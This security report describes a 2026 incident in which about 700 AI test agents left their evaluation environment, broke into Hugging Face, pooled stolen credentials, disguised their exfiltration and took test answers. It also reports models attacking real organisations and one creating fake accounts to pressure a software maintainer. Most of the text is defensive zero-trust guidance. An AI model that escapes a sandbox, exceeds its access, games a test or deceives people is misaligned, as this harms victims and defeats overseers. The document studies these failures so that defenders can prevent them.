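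The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of test solutions. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. They stopped there because they wanted answers to a test. A ransomware gang with administrator rights on the same clusters could have encrypted or deleted what it found, so a defender should judge this case by the damage that access made possible, not by the actual losses.

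### The pace of the attack

Hugging Face's investigators recovered 17,613 actions, according to the company's replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours later. That is an average of 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that the work was uneven. The hourly rates below account for the first and last days being partial.

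| Day | Actions | Per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the test environment, setting up |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking in, spreading between systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using the stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data, cleaning up |

Even the rate for 11 July understates how fast the agents sometimes acted. The connector credential gave them administrator rights on two clusters within one second. A security team that planned for one action every 22 seconds would have had no time to respond between those steps.

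The average also combines the work of many agents. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent because that is how the attack looked to the victim. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared discoveries, tools and stolen credentials on an improvised message board.

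The 700 agents averaged only about 25 recovered actions each over four and a half days. Some contributed more than others, but no single agent needed to be fast. Several could try different routes at the same time, and when one found a working credential, the rest could use it. Blocking one agent would have left the others running. Limiting requests per account would also have done little, since the agents had many accounts and most of their actions failed anyway.

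The total number of actions is only a rough measure of effort. It includes only the actions investigators could recover, mainly from logs on the outside machine the agents used as a base, and the agents also had other routes. Some of the actions never touched Hugging Face's systems, which the agents were inside for only about two and a half days.

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed it

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. It uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter, and the company says a combination of several such alerts revealed the intrusion. But the warning came late, and accounts differ on why. According to trackr.live and Delinea, the system connected the signals correctly but didn't raise their priority or page the team on call. According to noze, nothing had connected the signals while the attack was under way. This happened over a weekend,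 and the agents still had access on Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

To contain the intrusion, the security team cut the agents' network access, fixed the flaws in the dataset software and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also blocked every container from the metadata service and tightened the rules on which containers a cluster will start.

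During the response, the team retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine and matched them with Hugging Face's own. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of their traffic and sent it through ordinary public websites. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest by working out the encoding. Without that work, Hugging Face would have left most of them off its list of secrets to revoke.

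The company wanted to use AI for this analysis because nobody could read 17,000 actions by hand in time. It first tried leading commercial models, but its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. According to noze, Claude Opus and Fable were among the models affected.

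So the team ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Their developers could approve incident responders for wider access, but a company that applies during an attack may get approval too late.

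OpenAI's monitoring had failed in a similar way. On 27 June, it raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

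OpenAI learned of its role in the breach almost by accident. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about the package service finally led OpenAI's staff to stop the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies connected the tests to the breach on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

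OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what the agents had done. Catching an attack its designers have not seen would be a stronger test of the system.

Outside scrutiny of the case is limited. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier warnings. The evidence on the attack itself is stronger, because OpenAI and Hugging Face worked largely from different records and agree on the route and most of the timing.

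### Other tests that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. It found that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Delinea notes that the models used techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

In a different kind of incident, also in July, the AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack even if told that the target was a real, unrelated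 person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

This attack used a trust relationship that a company's gateways do not cover. Companies install code from outside projects, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept, often from people they have never met. If a maintainer had given in and accepted the malicious code, it could have reached users as an ordinary update.

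Google and Meta are also on the list, according to Martin's September article, which covers Google's disclosure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face case.

These cases show that AI agents can break into real companies without human direction, which tests on simulated ranges could not establish. They also show that ordinary weaknesses are enough. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened, but Hugging Face says the individual flaws were familiar and a capable human could have found them. They included overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. The agents found a combination that worked because they could keep trying after thousands of failures.

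Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such attacks succeed. The companies have not published how many comparable tests ended without incident, and the known cases were found because developers or victims looked for them and chose to report them. Nearly all the known cases involved models with reduced safeguards, run by organisations with plenty of computing power. A criminal group might have fewer agents and weaker models. It would also choose its victims and try to profit from them, whereas OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face only because they expected to find the answers there.

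## Finding and removing implicit trust between services

Most of what the agents did inside Hugging Face relied on permissions that one service had given another. Every company accumulates such permissions, because each one makes somebody's job easier and few people look at them together. To find them, a defender lists every principal (anything that has an identity), maps which principals can act as or on others, and works out how far an intruder could get. The defender then chooses which permissions to remove, replaces them with explicit checks, and confirms that necessary work still runs.

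Two US agencies publish the most detailed public guidance on finding and removing implicit trust between services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian agencies, covers planning in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025). The National Security Agency (NSA), which advises the military and its suppliers, breaks the work into individual tasks in *Network and Environment Pillar*. Both documents rest on engineering judgement. CISA's document describes how three organisations did the work, but gives no measurements of how much harder an intrusion became.

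### Inventory the principals

The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) starts with inventories of people, applications, data and "non-person entities" such as devices and software identities. The software identities usually need the most work because no one tells the IT department when a script falls out of use, whereas the personnel department does when an employee leaves.

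For each principal, the inventory should record an owner, a purpose, what it may do, where its credentials are stored and when it last used them. No single list contains all this, so the defender has to combine the identity provider's directory, the cloud provider's roles, the cluster's service accounts, the contents of the secret store and the approvals that employees have given to outside applications. Disagreements between these lists can point to problems. The defender should immediately investigate any account that appears in the logs but on no list, and consider removing any account without an owner.

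### Draw who can act as or on whom

On the map, an arrow runs from one system to another if an intruder who controlled the first could use it to get into the second. The intruder might administer the second system, run code on it, read its data, or impersonate it by using its password or requesting tokens in its name. Some arrows involve no network traffic between the two systems. For example, anyone who can edit a build script controls what the build server runs, even if they never connect to that server.

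To map the connections between services, the defender needs configuration data, which shows what the network permits, and traffic records, which show the connections that occur. CISA suggests tracking a system's communications to get a first list of its dependencies, then checking that the list is complete. The NSA's web guidance calls for more detail, in a matrix of the connections between workloads (running programs and the machines or containers that hold them). The matrix includes the ports the connections use, the processes behind them and the people or software identities behind those processes.

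Traffic records alone will often miss rare jobs. A 30-day recording has about a 33% chance of catching a job that runs once a quarter, and about an 8% chance of catching one that runs once a year. Traffic records also miss unused permissions, which an intruder can still use. These permissions are the easiest to remove because nothing depends on them.

### Links that network diagrams leave out

Five kinds of link rarely appear on a company's own diagrams.

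Many internal services answer any request that comes from inside the network or from a list of approved addresses. An address indicates where a request seems to come from but doesn't identify the program that sent it, and the router mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range shows how easily an address can mislead a service about the sender. *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability* (Griffiths, 2026) explains that network position came to stand in for identity because it was one of the few practical signals available. A defender can find these services by sending a harmless request without credentials from an approved address. If the service answers, it relies on the address.

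Shared service accounts combine permissions that should be separate. If the payroll, reporting and backup programs all log in to a database with one account, that account needs the permissions of all three. An intruder in the reporting program can read everything the backup program reads, and the database will log the same name whichever program made the request. On the map, the account should appear as a separate principal, with an arrow from every program that has its password.

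Build servers turn source code into running software. They execute code from many developers and outside projects, and they often hold credentials for every environment they deploy to. A person with no access to production may therefore be able to change it by editing a build job.

Services also commonly trust a forwarded user identity. A gateway logs in the user and passes the user's name to the services behind it, often as a line of plain text in the request. If those services accept the line unchecked, any program that can connect to them can write its own line and act as any user. The services should require a signed token meant for them, or at least accept the line only over a connection that provably comes from the gateway.

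A partner application, such as a scheduling tool that reads calendars and mailboxes, gets access when an employee or administrator approves it. The approval usually lasts until somebody withdraws it. The partner's servers use this access directly, so the company's device checks don't apply, and an intruder in the partner's systems can reach whatever the approval covers.

Broad access for a partner caused one of the best-known breaches in retail. The NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes the Target breach of 2013. A heating and air-conditioning contractor had access to the company's network to monitor temperatures and energy use. Criminals stole the contractor's credentials, used them to enter the network, and moved to the shop tills, which the contractor had no need to reach. They took the details of about 40 million payment cards.

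### Find what an intruder could reach

The following example has ten systems. It starts at a developer's workstation, because an intruder is likely to gain control of one eventually.

| System | What it opens | Why the link exists |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Build server | The developer controls build jobs |
| Build server | Secret store | Jobs need passwords and keys |
| Secret store | Deployment service, customer database, identity provider | It holds administrator credentials for all three |
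| Deployment service | Cluster | It installs software there |
| Cluster | Customer database, logging | Applications read customer data and write logs |
| Logging | Monitoring | It can change what monitoring displays |
| Identity provider | HR system | The HR system accepts its logins |

To find the workstation's blast radius, the defender lists every system it gives access to, then every system those give access to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds the build server, and the second adds the secret store. The third adds the deployment service, the customer database and the identity provider. The fourth adds the cluster and the HR system, the fifth adds logging, and the sixth adds monitoring. The workstation has only one outgoing link, but an attacker who controls it can reach all nine other systems.

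A computer can do this search in seconds, even for a company with many thousands of links, and so can an AI intruder that finds the same configuration files. The hard part for the defender is making the map accurate.

The search tends to overestimate what an intruder could reach, because it assumes that every link works and that an intruder who enters a system can use everything the system can do. Some links need two things at once. For example, a database password from the secret store is useless unless the network also lets the intruder connect to the database. The search can also underestimate the intruder's reach, because it omits links that are missing from the map. Running it backwards from the identity provider is also useful, because this lists every system from which an intruder could reach the provider.

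### Choose which links to cut

Every route in the example runs through the build server's access to the secret store. Removing that access would confine an intruder to the build server, but it would also stop the developers from deploying anything. The company can instead replace the access with permission to call only the deployment service.

| Change | Systems in reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
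| None | 9 | None |
| Cut only the cluster's direct access to the database | 9 | None |
| Let the build server call only the deployment service | 6 | Secret store, identity provider, HR system |
| Make both changes | 5 | Those three and the customer database |
| Make both, but let the deployment service read the whole secret store | 9 | None |

Cutting the cluster's access to the database achieves nothing by itself, because the secret store also gives access to the database. The change helps only once the build server has lost its access to the store. A company that judged each change separately would reject this one as useless.

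The last row shows a realistic mistake. The deployment service needs a credential for the cluster, and the easiest way to supply it is to give the service read access to the secret store. That one link undoes both changes. The store should release only the secret the service needs, or the service should have its own identity so that it needs no stored secret. If a secret store has separate permissions for different groups of secrets, the map should show each group as a separate system.

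The cluster's link to the database is hard to cut because the applications in the cluster probably need customer data. The company could instead put a small data service outside the cluster, which would add an eleventh system to the map. The service would return one customer's record at a time, and only if that customer had logged in. An intruder in the cluster could still request the records of customers who were logged in, and might find a flaw in the service, but could no longer copy the whole database with a single query.

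After both changes, the intruder can still reach five systems: the build server, deployment service, cluster, logging and monitoring. Some of this access is unavoidable, because the developer's job is to put software on the cluster. But the cluster only needs to add log entries. If it can't read, change or delete them, the intruder loses its ordinary route to logging and monitoring, which leaves three systems within reach. A flaw in how the logging system handles entries could reopen that route.

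The number of systems is a crude measure, because taking the identity provider out of reach matters far more than taking monitoring out of reach. The defender should weigh each system by the damage an intruder could do there. CISA suggests that organisations begin with the systems that are easiest to separate and move on to critical ones as they gain experience. That order makes sense for a first project or two. But an intruder may need only hours to gain administrator control, so a company shouldn't spend a year on the easy systems while a build server can still read the identity provider's administrator password.

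### Replace the links with explicit checks

The build server still has to call the deployment service, which has to accept some calls and reject others. Four kinds of control help with this at different points.

**Mutual TLS.** TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Normally the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, and the client checks it. In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate too. The two sides agree on new encryption keys, and each signs a record of the exchange with its private key. The other checks that signature using the public key in the certificate. An attacker who copies a certificate can't impersonate its owner without the private key, and can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection because it won't match the new exchange.

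The deployment service has then verified that the caller holds the build server's private key, and nobody can read or alter the traffic on the way. It has not checked whether the build server should be making this request. A common mistake is to accept any certificate signed by the company's own certificate authority. Every service can then call every other over an encrypted connection, much as it could without encryption on the old office network.

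Companies often leave mutual TLS to a service mesh, a set of small proxies that run beside the services and make connections for them. The certificate then identifies the proxy, so any other program on the machine that can send traffic through the proxy may connect under the same identity.

**Workload identity.** Mutual TLS needs a way to give each program the right key without storing yet another password. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, provides one. Each program gets a name made up of a trust domain, usually the company or one of its environments, and a path such as "payments/api". SPIRE, the best-known software that implements the standard, issues the identities as follows:

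1. An agent on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on. It may use a document signed by the cloud provider or a key held in a security chip.
2. The server tells the agent which programs may have an identity on that machine.
3. A program asks the agent for its identity and presents no password. The agent gets details of the calling process from the operating system, such as its user account, its container's labels or a fingerprint of its program file.
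4. If the details match a registered program, the program receives a private key and a certificate with its name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the agent renews it automatically.

In the example, the deployment service can identify itself to the cluster this way and doesn't have to read the secret store. However, an intruder who controls the machine's operating system can feed the agent false information and obtain the identity of any program registered there. An intruder who controls the central server can create any identity in the trust domain, so that server needs the same protection as an identity provider. SPIFFE also defines signed tokens for connections that pass through intermediaries, but these are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it.

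A compromised service still holds a valid identity. Suppose an intruder takes over the payroll application through a flaw in its code. The application's certificate is genuine, its signatures verify, and other services accept its calls. The certificate's short lifetime doesn't help while the intruder is inside, because the agent keeps renewing the certificate.

**Authorisation per request.** The receiving service should check every request, not just the opening of a connection, against a policy that names the caller, the action, the resource and any conditions. The deployment service's policy might let the build server install the customer application only in that application's part of the cluster, and only if a second person has approved the change. The service would refuse all other requests, including ones nobody had anticipated.

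This control does the most to contain a compromised service, because an intruder can take only the actions on the list. But the checks add delay and make every service depend on the policy decision point. Companies often reduce both problems by having services store recent decisions. The services are then relying on past approvals, so the company has to choose how long each one stays valid.

**Small network segments.** Traditional segmentation divides a network into a few large parts. In the NSA's example, IT staff can't reach the accounting department's part. Microsegmentation also separates employees, applications or workflows within a department. Microsoft's *Define Segmentation Strategy* advises companies to allow only the traffic that business operations explicitly require.

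A segment boundary is useful even if it verifies nothing about the caller, because it stops a connection before the service behind it has to handle any input. That protects a service even when the flaw is in the code that checks certificates. The attacks that models devised against hardened services in Zero Energy would not have worked against a service the models could not reach. Griffiths, who works for the connectivity vendor NetFoundry, argues on similar grounds that a company should first remove unnecessary connections and then apply its access policy to the few that are left. Griffiths cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31%.

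CISA distinguishes five places to enforce a segment: network devices, endpoints, container platforms, the hypervisors that run virtual machines, and cloud services. Each has drawbacks. Endpoint software keeps working when a laptop leaves the office and can identify which program is communicating, but it must be installed on every machine and may not run on old equipment. A firewall can cover old equipment but provides less information about the programs and people involved. CISA advises defenders to work out how an intruder could bypass a boundary and to monitor any bypass they can't block. For example, an intruder with administrator rights on a machine could turn off that machine's own filter, though a filter at the destination would still work.

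Many companies manage their segments from one central controller. That reduces mistakes, but the NSA warned in its 2024 guidance that the controller can become a priority target. The agency recommends separate, restricted roles for programs that send instructions to the controller, so that an intruder who steals one program's credentials does not gain full control of the network.

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
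|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The caller holds the private key for an accepted certificate | Whether the request is allowed |
| Workload identity | Which registered program holds the key, if the machine is sound | Whether an intruder controls the program |
| Authorisation per request | Policy allows this caller this action on this resource | Whether somebody tricked the caller into asking |
| Network segment | Only permitted systems can connect | Misuse of a permitted connection |

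### The confused deputy between services

Even when all four controls work perfectly, an intruder can get through by using a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy coined in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its output. When one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify which of its permissions should apply to the user's request.

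The payroll application, whose service account has unrestricted access to the database, is in the same position. If a flaw lets an employee change the record number in a request, the employee can get a colleague's salary without stealing a credential or taking over a machine. The application will fetch the record, and the database will return it because the certificate is valid and the query is allowed.

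The danger grows when services call one another in a chain. Griffiths describes an AI agent that authenticates correctly to a tool, which authenticates to an interface, which authenticates to a data service. Every step is valid, but together they may allow something nobody intended. The same can happen in chains of ordinary services, because the last service can identify only its immediate caller, not who started the request.

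The remedy is to pass on the original caller's authority. An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, supports this:

1. The employee logs in and sends the payroll application a token that is valid only for that application.
2. The application presents the token to an authorisation server, identifies itself, and asks for a new token for the salary database.
3. The server issues a short-lived token that names the employee, the application acting for the employee, the database and the permitted action.
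4. The database, or a service in front of it, checks the token as well as the application's certificate. It allows the request only if the employee may read this record *and* the application may read records of this kind.

A request is allowed only if both the employee and the application have permission to make it. Changing the record number no longer exposes a colleague's record, because the employee has no right to it. The application should not forward the first token down the chain, because every service that received the token could use it anywhere it was valid.

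This also limits what an intruder gains by taking over the application, though how much depends on who uses it. Suppose 5,000 employees can each see their own payslip, and 200 of them log in during a certain hour. An intruder who controls the application for that hour can read all 5,000 employees' payslips if it uses an all-powerful service account, but only those of the 200 whose tokens arrive if it passes on each user's authority. If one of the 200 is a payroll manager who may see everyone's payslips, the intruder can again read all 5,000, so the protection depends on how tightly the company limits its users' own permissions.

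Some jobs, such as the monthly salary run, have no user behind them. The program that runs such a job should have a separate identity with permission to do only that job and, if possible, only on the days when it runs. Old databases that recognise only one application account can't check two identities, so the company has to put a service in front of them to do it. That service also becomes a deputy, but it is small enough for the company to examine closely.

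### Confirm that nothing needed has broken

CISA recommends trying a new rule in permissive mode first. The system lets traffic through as before but records what the rule would have blocked, and these records show dependencies that the map missed. One organisation CISA describes refined its rules this way and had a pilot group of users test each system before turning on enforcement.

Permissive mode protects nothing, so it needs an end date. To choose one, the defender should ask owners about rare jobs, such as the quarterly accounts and the annual audit, instead of waiting for them to occur. Owners usually know about these jobs and can run them early, while the rule is still only recording. CISA also advises planning a way to reverse a change. For a critical link, the company should decide beforehand who may reverse the change and for how long, since an intruder with that power could also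 reopen the link.

The tests have to confirm that developers can still deploy the customer application. They also have to confirm that a request from the build server to the secret store now fails and is logged, because the rule blocking it may not be in force.

The connections used for disaster recovery are easy to forget because they go unused for years. The NSA's web guidance warns that major changes to segments can harm recovery plans. A backup system may need to write to every server while the policy decision point is down. The company should rehearse a recovery under the new rules and keep any emergency access closed until somebody needs it.

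### Old systems, exceptions and other costs

Some systems, such as factory controllers, medical devices and old business applications, can't use certificates or run extra software, and they often have weak protection of their own. CISA recommends replacing them where possible and otherwise restricting traffic to and from them as far as the work allows. A gateway in front of an old system can check identities for it, but everything behind the gateway still relies on implicit trust.

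In April, CISA (2026) announced a joint guide to zero trust for industrial equipment. In July, CISA and allied agencies added advice on building dedicated isolation points so that an operator can contain an attack and keep essential services running, according to *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026). Isolation points are also useful in an office network, for systems that a company can't fix before an intruder arrives.

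The work is considerable. The NSA's Discovery Phase has 14 activities, and the two further phases the NSA (2026) released in January have 36 and 41 activities. The full US military plan has 152. Vazdar, an expert quoted in ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*, points out that the plan is for defence and critical infrastructure and that not every organisation needs so much detail. A small firm could get much of the benefit by mapping a few dozen systems and cutting the links to its identity provider, secret store and backups.

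Even organisations ordered to do this work struggle with it. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully followed the guidance in their zero trust plans by August 2026. Officials cited limited staff and funding, among other reasons. The audit looked at plans, so it doesn't show how well the agencies' networks would withstand an intruder.

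Exceptions to the access rules accumulate over time. A supplier needs access for a week, or an old program fails under a new rule, and somebody allows a connection to keep work going. Griffiths describes allow-lists that have grown over years of such exceptions. If a company grants five a month and never closes any, it has 180 after three years. If each exception expires after three months unless its owner renews it, and owners renew one in five, only about 19 are open at any time.

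The NSA tells organisations to document exceptions for public-facing systems that can't move behind the usual protections, approve or reject each one, and reassess the approvals periodically. It also strongly recommends reviewing segments at least once a year, but an AI intruder can try every link within hours, so exceptions should expire automatically unless the owner renews them. Before approving an exception, the defender should add it to the map and run the search again. In the ten-system example, letting the deployment service read the secret store would look minor on a request form, but it would let an intruder reach all nine systems again.

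## Limiting what a stolen credential is worth

After a company cuts the links it doesn't need, anyone with the right credential can still use the rest. The company can't prevent every theft, but at each stage of a credential's life, from enrolment to revocation, it can make choices that limit what a thief gains.

### Enrolling the right person

An attacker who enrols under someone else's name does not need to steal a credential, because the identity provider issues them a genuine one that passes every later check. Companies that hire remotely are especially exposed, since they may post a laptop and a security key to someone they have seen only on video.

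NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63, revision 4, 2025) set rules for US federal systems. They describe injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts forged video between the camera and the system that checks it. NIST considers every kind of remote identity check vulnerable in some way, including a live call with trained staff. Providers must look for virtual cameras and analyse images for signs of forgery. On live calls, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as for the applicant to move an object in front of their face. NIST accepts that these defences won't stop every attack.

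The guidelines let an automated document check accept up to 10% of forged documents and require a remote face check to accept fewer than 7% of impostors. If the two checks failed independently, a forger facing systems at those limits would pass both about 0.7% of the time, and a hundred attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. This is a rough guide, because good systems do better than the limits and a forgery that fails once will often fail again. But software can make a hundred attempts under a hundred names, so a provider has to limit attempts across all applicants as well as for each one.

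NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* treats AI as a way to scale up known kinds of fraud, not as a separate threat. It lists an in-person check among the remedies for social engineering. An employer can do this with little effort by handing over the first security key in person, at least to anyone who will administer systems.

An intruder who takes over a logged-in session may also try to enrol an additional security key or phone, which would keep working after the employee changes the password. NIST requires a fresh login for this, normally as strong as the new key or phone will allow. The provider must also notify the employee through a separate channel.

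### Choosing what to issue

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the employee's device uses the private key to sign a new challenge at each login. The browser offers the passkey only to the site it belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. A device-bound passkey stays on one phone or security key, while a synced passkey is copied between a person's devices through a cloud account, so its safety depends on that account.

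Rajagopalan (2026), an engineer at the security vendor Netskope, explains in *Identity in the Age of AI* that NIST now accepts synced passkeys at the middle of its three assurance levels under certain conditions. Rajagopalan sees this as a concession to usability, since people avoid login methods they find awkward. Microsoft suggests device-bound passkeys for administrators and synced ones for many other staff. That makes sense because an administrator's account is worth much more to an intruder.

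Applications mostly use tokens. Under OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application access to another, an application receives an access token and presents it with each request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

| Credential | Who can use a copy | How long it lasts | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Anyone, unless the login also requires a second factor | Until somebody changes it | Reset it and end the sessions it opened |
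| Passkey | Nobody can readily copy a device-bound one; a synced one is open to whoever takes over the syncing account | Until somebody removes it | Remove the public key from the account and end open sessions |
| API key | Anyone | Often until somebody deletes it | Delete it at the service and give every program that used it a new one |
| Bearer token | Anyone, wherever services accept it | Often minutes or hours for an access token, and much longer for a refresh token | Revoke the refresh token; some services accept the access token until it expires |
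| Sender-constrained token | Only someone who can also use the private key | As for a bearer token | As for a bearer token, or stop accepting the key |

A passkey protects only the login. After that, the browser receives a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with every request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it, so a thief who copies it can use the employee's account without the passkey.

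### Giving access for one task

Many administrators have standing privilege, meaning they keep their full access even when they are not using it. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, published an article recommending just-in-time access instead. An administrator requests a particular permission, the policy decision point checks the request, and the permission expires when the task is done.

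A database administrator might need full rights for only three hours a week. If the account has standing privilege, anyone who steals it has those rights for all 168 hours. Just-in-time access grants them only for the three hours, less than 2% of the week, so an attacker who uses the stolen account at a random time will usually have only ordinary rights.

An automated attacker can wait for those three hours, though, or request the rights itself. Approval has to depend on something the attacker doesn't have, such as a touch on the administrator's security key or the consent of a second person. That person should approve from their own authenticated account, not on a call. Rajagopalan reports that in 2024, deepfaked executives on a call persuaded a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million in fifteen payments. The criminals didn't need to steal a password, because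 the worker already had authority to pay.

The permission should also be narrow, because an hour's access to one database exposes far less than an hour's access to all of them. The system that grants temporary permissions needs strong protection, since an intruder who controls it can approve any request.

Software can work the same way, with a credential issued for each job. Rajagopalan cites SPIFFE as an example of a framework that issues identities for a single transaction, but SPIFFE certificates usually last longer than the transaction and renew automatically. The company still needs a policy that limits the program to its current task.

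### Keeping secrets out of files

Credentials end up in places nobody designed to hold them. Rajagopalan mentions source code, configuration files and screenshots pasted into chats. In the Hugging Face case, the place was a public dataset.

A language model can read every file in a collection, while a human intruder has to guess which ones are worth opening. For example, 100,000 support tickets of 500 words each contain 50 million words, which would take a person about 3,300 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading them would use roughly two-thirds of the token budget that AISI gave a model for each attempt on The Last Ones. A model can also recognise passwords that a simple search would miss, such as when a colleague has written that the password is the street name followed by the year.

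Cleaning up takes four steps, and their order matters:

1. **Search.** The company looks for known key formats and for strings random enough to be keys. It should cover logs, tickets, shared documents and chats as well as code. A language model running on the company's own machines can look for passwords in ordinary sentences without sending them to an outside provider.
2. **Revoke, then delete.** Deleting a key from the current version of a file leaves it in the file's history, in backups and in any copies people have made. The key stops being dangerous only when the service refuses it.
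3. **Replace.** Where possible, the program gets a workload identity and needs no stored secret. Otherwise, a secret store releases one secret to one program.
4. **Prevent new leaks.** The company blocks code submissions that contain keys, removes credentials from log entries before saving them, and warns customers who paste a key into a support form.

A search for exposed credentials will always miss some, and short lifetimes help most with those. A five-minute token in last month's log has expired, so it is useless to whoever finds it.

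### Binding a token to a key

Sender-constrained tokens protect against the use of a copied token while it is still valid. Two Internet Engineering Task Force standards for OAuth require the client (the application making the request) to prove that it can use a private key, though each uses a different form of proof.

The older standard is RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. It builds on mutual TLS:

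1. The client connects to the authorisation server with its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The server issues an access token that contains a hash of that certificate, a short fingerprint that practically no other certificate shares.
3. The client connects to the resource with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The resource computes the hash of the certificate on this connection and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

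This method ties a token to one client certificate. A thief who copies the token can't open a connection under that certificate without the private key. The method suits services that already use mutual TLS, but a client that renews its certificate every hour also needs new tokens every hour.

Browsers handle client certificates awkwardly, and many applications can't control the encrypted connection beneath them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, therefore put the proof inside the request. Their standard is RFC 9449, and it works as follows:

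1. The client creates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the type and address of the request, the time and a unique identifier.
2. The authorisation server checks the signature and issues a token tied to that public key.
3. For every later request, the client signs a new proof that also includes a hash of the token.
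4. The resource checks that the proof's public key is the one tied to the token, that the token's hash is correct, and that the proof was made for this type of request and this address. It refuses the request if any of these checks fails.

A stolen proof is of little use elsewhere because it covers only one address and one moment. But DPoP doesn't sign the content of the request, so it relies on ordinary encryption to prevent changes in transit. Malicious code in the client can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. Fett and colleagues address this by having the server supply an unpredictable value that each proof must include. This feature is optional, and a company that expects automated attackers should turn it on.

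Device Bound Session Credentials apply a similar idea to browser sessions. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains why Google built them into Chrome. Malware on a computer can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and no software can reliably prevent this. So at login, the browser has the computer's security chip create a key pair whose private key never leaves the chip. The website issues a short-lived cookie, which the browser can renew only by proving that it can still use the key.

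The cookie is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires. Google reports that session theft has fallen significantly where it uses the system, but gives no figure. According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the protection has been on by default for Workspace users in Chrome on Windows since May. Other websites have to add support themselves. Single sign-on also leaves a gap, because an employee has one session with the identity provider and another with each application. In April, Google was still working on a way to tie them all to the same key.

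None of these methods stops malware that stays on the legitimate device. The malware can't copy a key out of the chip, but it can have the chip sign with that key, as the browser does. Fett and colleagues describe the same problem with malicious code inside a web page, and think DPoP most likely has no feasible defence against it. An attacker who obtains the identity provider's signing key can also get around these methods by forging tokens tied to its own key.

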